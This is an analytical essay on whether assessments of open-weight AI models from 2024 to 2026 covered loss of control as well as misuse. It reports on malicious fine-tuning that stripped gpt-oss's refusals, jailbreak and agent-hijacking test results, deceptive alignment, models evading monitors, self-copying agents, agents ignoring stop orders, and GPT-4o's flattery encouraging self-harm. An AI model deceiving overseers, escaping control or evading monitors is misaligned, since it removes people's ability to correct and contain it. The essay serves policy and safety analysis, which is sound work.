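The weapons example is not hard to adapt to autonomy. Officials could measure how much human help an agent needs to set up a working copy of itself on a new server, from an expert engineer's help down to none, instead of how much training a weapon-maker needs. They could measure where the copy could run, from a large data center that checks its customers to an ordinary laptop, instead of where the weapon-maker could get the materials.

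If an agent needed both an expert and a data center, officials would do nothing. If it needed no help and only a laptop, they would consider restricting the weights of similar models. For the cases in between, they might ask cloud companies to check their customers more carefully.

This invented grid has an obvious gap, because it measures what an agent can do but not whether it would do it without being asked. The grid would also need a measure of that, which is harder to create. But NTIA did not need a dangerous agent to exist in 2024 to choose a threshold for later ones, just as it had not needed a dangerous model to write the weapons example.

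The effect of the omission is clearest here. Writing down a threshold restricts nobody and takes few resources, so most arguments for leaving loss of control out of decisions about restrictions don't apply to it. Even people who strongly oppose restricting open models support early warning systems for AI risks.

### The case for leaving it out

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework, argue that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give restricting open releases as an example of a burdensome policy, and doubt that a government could persuade people who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

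Narayanan and Kapoor then ask whether estimates of the risk could provide the justification. They write about human extinction, which is far more extreme than most failures of control, but much of what they say about method applies to both.

People have to rely on personal judgment to estimate the risk of extinction from AI because there are no similar cases to draw on, whereas an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will lose control of an AI system. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have data on small ones and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.

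Those judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasting specialists with strong track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasting specialists gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the chart.

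Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records are a poor guide to who forecasts rare disasters well. In it, two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. People could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters for their whole careers without anyone being able to prove it from their scores.

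*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, makes a similar argument, concluding that empirical data can inform such estimates but is mostly unreliable in the range that matters. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a track record is informative, but object to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy.

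If they are right, nobody could choose a reliable value of *q* for the example above. The tournament's two medians fall on either side of the example's 1% threshold, though neither measures the danger of a single release.

A reader who commented under the essay asked whether, if the risk is too uncertain to justify restrictions, it isn't also too uncertain for anyone to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, in a footnote, is that the burden of evidence is on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle, close to NTIA's demand for significant evidence, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. It supports a decision not to restrict models on loss-of-control grounds, but gives no reason to leave the subject out of the analysis.

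The concern about power is a separate and in some ways stronger argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create its own dangers. Many applications would rely on the same few models, so an attacker who found one flaw could exploit it everywhere, as worm writers did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' employees would have the deep access that safety research needs. A leak or a failed alignment method would do more damage to a society that had counted on restrictions and neglected its other defenses.

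They acknowledge that encouraging open-source AI helps if AI is a normal technology but could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it isn't. They recommend that policymakers cautiously promote open releases for now and get better at changing course. Their advice is close to NTIA's, and they reached it after discussing misalignment at some length.

They also think the main defenses against misaligned AI, such as better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure, are the same as those against misuse. A hospital network that can withstand human hackers is also harder for a runaway agent to break into. This supports a narrow scope, because if most of the useful measures are the same, an assessment that covers only misuse will still recommend many of the right ones.

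### Where misuse is a poor guide

Arguments about misuse apply only partly to autonomous AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is futile to rely on a model's own safeguards against misuse, because a harmful request often looks harmless. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from a scam. But when an agent breaks into a server without being told to, the break-in doesn't stem from a user's hidden purpose, and the model that plans it has the relevant information. Safeguards inside the model may therefore matter more for autonomous AI risk than for misuse, but anyone can remove them from open weights.

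Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues from misuse throughout. It sets a higher bar for rules that burden people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company that builds a useful tool a criminal then abuses. When an agent causes harm while an honest user is running it, there is no criminal, and the developer may well be partly responsible. An analyst who considers only misuse will therefore tend to underestimate how fair restrictions on developers might be. This may be the most plausible way for a narrow scope to favor openness, although NTIA did not make this argument.

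The same essay says open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones and concludes that restrictions could gain only that much time. But a short lag also weakens one of the better arguments for NTIA's approach, which relied on closed models to give the government time to prepare. A few months is not long for an agency to test a model, agree on what the results mean and act on them.

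Calling a risk "speculative" can support more than one conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

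In the two-year example, though, this kind of uncertainty makes waiting worthwhile, because a test can show whether the danger exists. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend funding research and monitoring, and they mention research on AI risks as one reason to favor open models. That works if researchers can learn what they need from models that are safe to release, but it doesn't help with a danger that first appears in the model being considered for release.

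AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the 2025 essay and rejects the practice of classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast AI will advance.

One of AI Futures Project's objections doesn't depend on that forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to test AI in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions should fail early. AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital may take a long time to approve software that predicts sepsis, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors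 were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without going through their institutions.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models. A hospital can ask the developer of a closed model how the hospital's staff are using it, and the developer can cut off a reckless customer. Nobody has to approve what a person does with a downloaded model. Most people who download one will use it sensibly, but that doesn't help much if the few careless users cause the damage.

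### What NTIA would have recommended

Including autonomy would probably not have changed NTIA's main recommendation in July 2024. NTIA advised against restrictions despite discussing weapons at length, and a chapter on loss of control would have rested on weaker evidence.

According to NTIA, the agents of 2024 could not carry out complex tasks independently, so the chance that any one of that year's models would escape control and cause a disaster was presumably very small. In the two-year example, a small enough *q* favors immediate release even with a perfect test. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay considered misalignment and still gave similar advice. This is only modest evidence that leaving out autonomy did not tilt the 2024 conclusions, because Narayanan and Kapoor already favored openness and had helped write the framework that NTIA used.

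To reach a different recommendation, NTIA would have had to change who bears the burden of proof, for instance by asking developers to show that a model is safe before they publish its weights. That rule would also have affected models that might help with weapons, so adding autonomy to the report would not have been enough to produce it. Writing a chapter on autonomy might have made NTIA more uneasy about its demand for evidence, since evidence of this danger could come especially late. But that is guesswork, and NTIA had already noticed the problem and kept the demand.

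A wider scope would have made a difference in the monitoring plan. NTIA's portfolio of risks could have included a threshold for loss of control. Its audits of closed models could have checked whether agents take computing power they weren't given or resist an order to stop. Its criteria for testing before release could have required a trial with the safeguards removed and the tools attached. Instead, NTIA asked for such testing to consider "the complete spectrum of model uses", which covers what people do with a model but not what it might do unasked.

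It is unclear how much a better plan would have achieved, because the government still lacked much of the capacity to carry it out, and the executive order behind the report remained in force for less than six months after the report's publication by NTIA.

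## 2024 to 2026: assessments that stayed with misuse

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the same US department as NTIA. Its AI Safety Institute released the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a set of guidelines for developers, in July 2024, the month of NTIA's report, and a second draft in January 2025. Later in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous other people could make its new open-weight models, and the US government tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This work dealt with misuse or with subjects even further from loss of control, such as censorship, but OpenAI's researchers gave specific reasons for leaving out one risk connected with autonomy.

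### NIST's guidelines

NTIA had read the executive order's control-evasion clause as a warning about AI systems that escape their operators. In the same month, NIST, an agency in the same department, treated it as a matter of human misuse. NIST's draft lists ways people might misuse a model, and one of them, between cyberattacks and sexual imagery, is to "aid deception and obfuscation". This repeats the end of the clause but leaves out the evasion of human control, so it could describe ordinary fraud. Neither agency did much with the clause.

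The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out six months later and omits deception from the corresponding list, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual imagery. NIST still gives the order's full definition in a footnote and in the glossary. A model could therefore fall under the guidelines because it is good at evading human control, even though all seven objectives in the guidelines concern misuse.

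The second draft also has a narrower stated scope. In the first, NIST set aside bias, discrimination, hallucination and some unspecified risks to public safety. In the second, it adds in a footnote that the guidelines do not cover "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety", which would exclude an agent that escapes from a careless operator. NIST states this exclusion plainly and tells developers to manage the excluded risks too, with the help of its other guidance. An appendix on chemical and biological risks departs slightly from the footnote by suggesting that organizations may also consider unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise, but this is still harm that people cause by using a model.

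A developer who follows the guidelines starts by writing "threat profiles". Each one describes a malicious task, the people who might attempt it, how they could use the model, and how this would cause harm. The shopkeeper in the earlier example would not fit in a threat profile, because she only wanted higher sales.

NIST discusses autonomous systems in an appendix on measurement. A developer can measure how much a model helps a person with a task, or let the model do the task alone, for instance by finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice hacking exercise. NIST explains that in most misuse a malicious person directs the system as a tool, although the system may carry out some steps without help. This treats autonomy as a feature of the tool and the person using it as the source of the danger.

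Much of the testing advice from NIST would also suit an autonomous system. NIST suggests that developers fine-tune a model and add software around it to get the best performance they can, and that they test it without safeguards, with them, and as part of a larger system. It also suggests a margin of safety, since people may find new ways to misuse or extend a model after its release. A developer who did all this to test for hacking risks would have most of what a loss-of-control test requires, and would mainly need to add a record of what the model does without being asked.

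### Marginal risk becomes marginal misuse risk

In the first draft of the guidelines, NIST already asked developers to compare a model with the other models and digital tools available to a malicious person. In the second draft, NIST made this comparison part of the scope. The guidelines apply to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which NIST calls the marginal risk. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main revisions, along with changes to make the guidelines more useful to developers of open models.

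The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, had asked for something like this when it urged NIST to align the guidelines with the marginal-risk standard in NTIA's report. The group later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. More than 70 experts sent comments on the first draft, so it is hard to tell whose comments mattered most.

NIST's guidelines align only partly with NTIA's report, which defines marginal risk in two ways. NIST's version matches the narrower definition, which covers only intentional misuse. A developer who learned the method from these guidelines would have no reason to think it could apply to anything else.

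NIST's advice on releasing weights became milder between the drafts. In July 2024, NIST told developers to increase access to a model, including by publishing its weights, only when they had adequately managed the misuse risk. It also told them to decide in advance what level of risk they would not accept for each threat profile, and to consider modifying, delaying or cancelling a planned release that failed the test.

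In January 2025, NIST instead asked developers to match safeguards to a model's expected capabilities. It no longer listed cancellation as an option for a release that failed, though an appendix still mentions delaying a model's development. NIST also suggested that developers consider offering a model through their own service first, to learn about its effects before publishing the weights, because their options are "severely limited" afterward. That suggestion is not specific to misuse. A developer that watched customers run agents on a closed version for six months could learn something about how those agents misbehave, if it checked for misbehavior.

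### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tested the larger one before release. They criticize developers for assessing earlier open models by reporting how often they refused dangerous requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but anyone who downloads it can change it.

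Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero while its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, and let it use a web browser and other tools.

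They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

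The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It generally did better than the other open-weight models, though often only slightly. Its lead over them was statistically significant on one new test, about troubleshooting laboratory work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

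The extra training hardly helped with hacking. The model scored below o3 on every test. In simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would make it hard to break in unnoticed.

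### From the results to the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before release the company first asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High even after robust fine-tuning. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests at least one other open-weight model already matched or came close to gpt-oss's score.

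The first answer is about absolute risk and the second about marginal risk, and OpenAI relied on both. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release, which also depended on factors such as threat models and available safeguards. They expected the release to add slightly to the biological capability that was already public.

This study is much closer to what Kapoor and colleagues asked for than most of the studies they reviewed in 2024. It compares an open model with closed and open alternatives, and it examines the model an attacker would have rather than the one OpenAI released. Most of the tests are still harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, as Wallace and colleagues admit, and nobody measured whether novices could do more with the model than without it.

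OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overstated how much risk gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited and the tools around the model were simple, so a determined attacker might get more capability out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

Wallace and colleagues gave the marginal comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. This step in the reasoning is odd, because if nobody can recall a model, how dangerous it is in itself surely matters at least as much as how it compares with other open-weight models.

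"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" warns other developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of small steps adds up to High capability or beyond. It also suggests that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI had already begun to treat one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology the month before gpt-oss came out.

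### Two sentences on self-improvement

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of severe risk, including AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues focused on the other two and did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement. They explain in two sentences that it was "not close to high capability" and that a little extra training was unlikely to raise the relevant "agentic capabilities" much.

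These reasons are better than calling the risk "speculative", because they concern a particular model at a particular time and can be checked. The hacking tests lend them some support. Most of the model's failures in those tests had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, and extra training did not fix these problems. An agent that gives up halfway through an exercise is unlikely to earn money and keep itself running on rented servers for a month.

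That evidence has limits. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which a model performed better with improved software around it, which helped it keep track of its work and delegate parts of it, but they did not build such software for gpt-oss. Somebody else could do so after the release, and such software is meant to fix the kind of weaknesses gpt-oss showed as an agent.

A larger gap is that self-improvement differs from loss of control. A model might be useless at AI research and still copy itself to another server, or excel at AI research and do exactly as it is told. If OpenAI had fully tested all three of its categories, it would have learned more about what gpt-oss could do as an agent, but not what it tended to do unprompted.

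OpenAI was well placed to study how a model behaves under a careless operator, because it had built the kind of model that people worry about in that setting, with its refusals removed and tools attached. It scored this model on whether it solved the tasks. The paper has one small observation about the model's conduct. During the hacking exercises, the researchers blocked web pages that contained the solutions, and they saw no case of the agent using its browser to cheat, which they checked to keep the scores valid. A similar check for other things the agent wasn't supposed to do would have taken little work compared with the fine-tuning.

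None of this shows that OpenAI should have kept gpt-oss closed. The model performed so poorly as an agent that a test for loss of control would probably have supported its release. However, Wallace and colleagues offer their method as guidance for other developers. A developer that copies it for a much better agent will have a careful procedure for biology and hacking, but only two sentences on autonomy, which may no longer be true.

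### The government tests DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute, evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI compared them with four American models, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Because there were open-weight models on both sides, this comparison of Chinese and American models can't show what openness adds to the risk.

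According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, although their global use was rising fast. CAISI said their security flaws and censorship could pose risks to application developers, consumers and national security.

The security tests included attempts to hijack agents with malicious instructions that divert them from the user's task. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.

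Of the government work described here, this test comes closest to loss of control, because the agent stops serving the person running it. But the agent does so on an outsider's orders, so the test doesn't show whether it would steal data on its own initiative. The result is still useful to someone like the shopkeeper, who gives an agent access to her accounts and lets it read whatever it finds online.

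CAISI also tried to jailbreak the models. BABL AI reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This difference matters to a business that uses a model unmodified, but much less for what a determined person could do with downloaded weights, since OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero.

The evaluation carried out part of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July. The plan directs CAISI to research Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It argues for open models on the grounds of commerce, research and influence abroad. Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) quotes the plan as saying that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up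 to the developer", and that the government should support open models.

### International and later work

*AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a chapter on the benefits and risks of open weights. The chapter ends with marginal benefits and risks, which the OECD treats as one part of a "holistic" assessment. None of the primer's chapter or section headings mentions autonomy or loss of control. *AI openness*, an OECD post about the primer, describes the debate over gpt-oss as one between people who welcomed the transparency and people who feared malicious uses. Its account of the debate includes no one who worried about what the model might do by itself.

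A later OECD paper covers only the benefits of openness. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports that the OECD left the risks for future research.

The 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues also focuses mostly on misuse. It leaves out loss of control on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse. Neither NTIA nor OpenAI had offered this kind of marginal-risk argument for leaving it out. Tse and colleagues accept that the danger may be real and deny only that openness adds to it.

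| Assessment | Risks covered | Treatment of autonomy | Position on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, first draft (July 2024) | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception, abusive sexual imagery | No risk category of its own | Publish weights only once misuse risk is adequately managed |
| NIST, second draft (January 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, abusive sexual imagery | A feature of the tool; accidents excluded | Match safeguards to the risk; consider releasing in stages |
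| White House plan, on open models (July 2025) | Emphasis on commercial and strategic value | No part in the case for open models | Up to the developer, with government support |
| Wallace and colleagues (August 2025) | Biology and hacking | Self-improvement set aside, with two reasons | Results supported release |
| OECD primer (2025) | Illustrative and marginal risks | No heading of its own | Explains the trade-offs to governments |
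| NIST, CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation (September 2025) | Security and censorship, alongside performance and cost | Hijacking of agents by outsiders | Compares countries, not open with closed models |
| Tse and colleagues (2026) | Mainly misuse | Loss of control left out, with a reason | Compare with closed models and existing tools |

### What became of NTIA's monitoring plan

Hogan Lovells' *NIST and NTIA publish key resources on AI risk management and safety* sums up NTIA's 2024 advice as "regulatory forbearance and monitoring". The forbearance continued after the administration that requested the advice left office, and the 2025 AI Action Plan goes further by promoting open weights. According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the White House directed NTIA to bring interested parties together and speed up the adoption of open-weight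 models by small and medium-sized businesses.

The monitoring fared worse because developers no longer had to supply some of the information it needed. The executive order had required them to report the results of their safety tests to the government, including any on self-replication, but that requirement ended with the order on January 20, 2025. Companies could still share such results voluntarily.

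Some of the work begun under the order continued without it. NIST released the second draft of its guidelines five days before the order ended and kept the comment period open until March. The guidelines were based on a statute and a national security memorandum as well as the order. NIST asks developers in the guidelines to watch for misuse and publish reports about it. NTIA had recommended testing open-weight models, and CAISI tested DeepSeek's.

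But NTIA planned for officials to collect evidence, judge it against thresholds set beforehand, and then consider restrictions or other measures. CAISI's evaluation belongs to the first stage, collecting evidence. It is unclear whether any agency ever wrote down a threshold for open weights, for loss of control or any other risk. The White House's 2025 plan leaves release decisions to developers, so it is also unclear what officials would do if a model crossed a threshold.

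NTIA's 2024 report found too little evidence to decide and recommended a way to collect more, but the government has since stopped doing much of the collecting. Without that work, the report's finding becomes a standing policy with no occasion to reconsider it, and the government's demand for significant evidence becomes much harder to satisfy. If the evidence is still thin in a few years, that may reflect the reduced collection more than the models themselves.

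Waiting also had value in the two-year example only because somebody ran a test at the end of the first year. A government can still restrict next year's models, but it first has to notice a reason to do so.

NTIA did not base its advice on the view that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A supporter of open weights could take that view and argue that the advice never needed the monitoring, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who place the burden there too, still recommend monitoring. Anyone who cites the 2024 report in support of the 2025 policy should mention that the report came with conditions.

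Developers and other researchers also test open-weight models. OpenAI tested gpt-oss more thoroughly than NTIA had asked any developer to, and researchers elsewhere publish their own evaluations. But each developer chooses what to test, as OpenAI did with biology and hacking, and then judges its own release. Careful testing by one company also doesn't make up for several others that test very little. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and between countries, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

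Losing the monitoring plan probably matters more for loss of control than for misuse. Developers and governments have kept producing evidence about weapons and hacking because their lists of risks already included those categories. NTIA had put off discussing loss of control, which implied that somebody would return to it once AI agents had improved. Neither NIST's second draft nor CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek returned to it, and NTIA's next assignment on open weights was to help small businesses adopt them.

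## 2025 and 2026: assessments that include loss of control

If leaving out autonomy tilts an assessment toward openness, assessments that include it should be more cautious about open weights. Several publications from 2025 and 2026 cover both loss of control and open weights, so they can be used to test this. The test is only rough, because most of them discuss the two subjects separately and focus mainly on misuse when they discuss open weights.

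### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* belong to a series that governments started after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both, and about a hundred experts contributed to each. Neither edition recommends specific policies, so readers have to infer a view of openness from what the writers emphasize.

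The 2025 edition has a full section on loss of control. Experts agreed that the AI systems of the time posed no meaningful risk of actively undermining human control, but they disagreed about later systems. The edition lists ten capabilities, including deception, hacking and self-copying, that in some combination might allow a system to undermine human control. Much of the concern is about "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its overseers' aims and might behave well only while people are watching. If this problem is common and AI progress is extremely fast, governments that wait for the risk to become clear may have too little time to prepare.

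The writers say that "a single motivated person in possession of a sufficiently capable AI system" might be able to deliberately hand over control by telling the system to resist interference and ignore any later orders. Researchers had done little work on safeguards against this, and there was limited evidence about how many people would want to try. The passage doesn't mention open weights, but it clearly bears on them because publishing a model's weights puts the model in the possession of anyone who downloads them.

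The section on open weights, about fifty pages later, doesn't mention someone who sets an agent loose. According to the 2025 edition, the risks of open-weight models are "largely" about malicious or misguided use. That description would include such a person, but the examples are chemical weapons, cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and political fake news.

The section mentions loss of control once, in a paragraph about flaws that spread when developers build an open model into many products. One such flaw is a model's ability to trick the systems that monitor it. Closed models can have the same flaw, so the paragraph weighs the difficulty of fixing every open copy against the chance that more outsiders will find the problem. This is a marginal-risk argument about a misaligned model, but the section doesn't say which consideration is stronger.

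The 2025 edition also reports a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness as marginal risks. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who led the work on the marginal-risk framework, were in the writing group, and four of their co-authors were senior advisers. So some of the people reporting the consensus had proposed the method, though dozens of others also contributed to the report.

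The 2025 definition of marginal risk, unlike the 2024 paper's, doesn't mention intent, so it could cover risk from a misaligned agent. But according to the 2025 source, studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies", and an assessor who relied on those would miss an agent that acts unprompted.

By February 2026 the language had changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk "one approach" to open weights, and one that is complex in practice. It also says that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks of open-weight models before releasing them, and should test them more than closed models because bad actors can fine-tune an open-weight model and remove its protections. This is strong language for a publication that makes no specific policy recommendations.

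The open-weight section of the 2026 edition still mentions loss of control only once, again in connection with a model that can get around monitoring. The section is more cautious than it was a year earlier but says little more about autonomy. The 2026 edition estimates that open models had by then narrowed the gap with closed ones to less than a year.

The 2026 edition does contain most of what a combined analysis would need. Its section on loss of control describes three features of the setting in which people deploy an AI system:

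- Criticality is how important the surrounding systems are. An agent that helps run a power grid can do more damage than one that sorts photographs.
- Access means the channels and resources an agent can use, such as the internet or rented computers.
- Permissions are the actions an agent may take, such as running code, opening accounts or spending money.

Whoever runs an open-weight model decides on all three features. They also decide on "sandboxing" (restricting an agent's ability to affect the outside world), which the 2026 edition recommends elsewhere as a protection against autonomous behavior. The discussion of the three features doesn't mention open weights, so readers have to make the connection themselves.

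### The European code

European rules oblige some developers to assess loss of control, whether or not they publish their weights. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out how developers of the most advanced models can manage what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks. According to CSET, the Georgetown center whose explainer on agents NTIA quoted in 2024, developers must always assess four of these:

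- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Loss of control therefore has the same formal standing as weapons. The European Commission's press release announcing the code also mentioned "loss of control over the model", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The phrase doesn't specify whether this means control by the developer or by whoever runs a copy.

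CSET describes a process in which the developer estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and, if it isn't, takes measures and repeats the assessment until it is. This tests absolute risk, whereas NTIA's three conditions compare a release with what already exists. Under the test as CSET summarizes it, a developer could not pass just by showing that a competitor had released something equally dangerous, though the competitor's model could still affect the developer's estimate of how likely the harm is.

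An earlier version of the code, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, explains that the transparency rules don't apply to models under a free and open-source license that meets the AI Act's conditions, unless the models have systemic risk. The safety rules apply to every developer of a model with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of such a model must assess loss of control just as the developer of a closed model must.

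In a statement listed under *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the chapter said they had assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 developers. They said systemic risk mainly concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also sets a training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's executive order.

Defining systemic risk by the most advanced models creates a problem similar to that of moving baselines. As the best closed models improve, an open-weight model with last year's capabilities falls further behind them, even though it is no less able to escape an operator than before. The duties could still apply if the model is over the computing threshold.

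The European case is only weak evidence that scope matters, even though the rules cover autonomy and give powerful open models no exemption from the safety duties. Samwald and colleagues also had to address weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Any of these could give a model systemic risk, so the exemption would end at the same point if loss of control were not on the list. The code is also hardly a judgment against openness, since it treats open and closed models alike.

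The same test may still be harder for an open-weight developer to pass. Suppose two companies find that their agents sometimes ignore an order to stop. The company with the closed model can promise to monitor its customers' agents and withdraw the model if the problem gets worse. The open-weight developer must either reduce the risk before release, using measures that will still work however people modify the weights, or not release the weights.

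### California

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) advised the state, which has since passed a law on advanced AI. Bommasani, one of the two lead writers, had worked on the marginal-risk framework, as had senior advisers Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song.

According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the California report mentions loss of control, and the state's Senate Bill 53 then included it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models should identify, respond to and report. Four people who left takeover scenarios out of a 2024 framework for open models helped with the California report the next year. Their earlier omission may have reflected the kind of paper they were writing more than a settled view that the subject was not worth mentioning.

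A mention in a report on frontier policy as a whole is weak evidence of anyone's views on open weights. But the law raises a practical problem for open-weight developers. A company can report only the incidents it learns of, and these developers by default don't see what happens to downloaded copies. If an agent running on a downloaded copy escapes its owner's control, the developer may first learn of it from the news.

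### A cautious paper about tampering

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer. Its 22 authors include Bommasani and other contributors to the marginal-risk framework, and people who have campaigned about extinction risk, such as Bengio and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. This group was as likely as any to consider open weights and loss of control together.

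None of the 16 problems is about loss of control. The paper mostly concerns tampering, in which people change a model after release to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues include only technical safeguards that raise distinct questions for open weights and that users can't trivially switch off. This tends to exclude problems that open and closed models share, and misalignment is largely a shared problem.

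Still, one of Casper and colleagues' main examples involves a model that misbehaved in a way its developer had not intended, without any malicious user. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside testers found that the updated model flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues use this contrast to show that open release is irreversible.

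The paper's technical findings also bear on autonomy, perhaps more than Casper and colleagues bring out. Filtering the training data is one of the more durable safeguards for open-weight models, because fine-tuning can't simply uncover knowledge the model never learned, such as the details of dangerous pathogens. But they report that filtering works much better for whole fields of knowledge than for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests.

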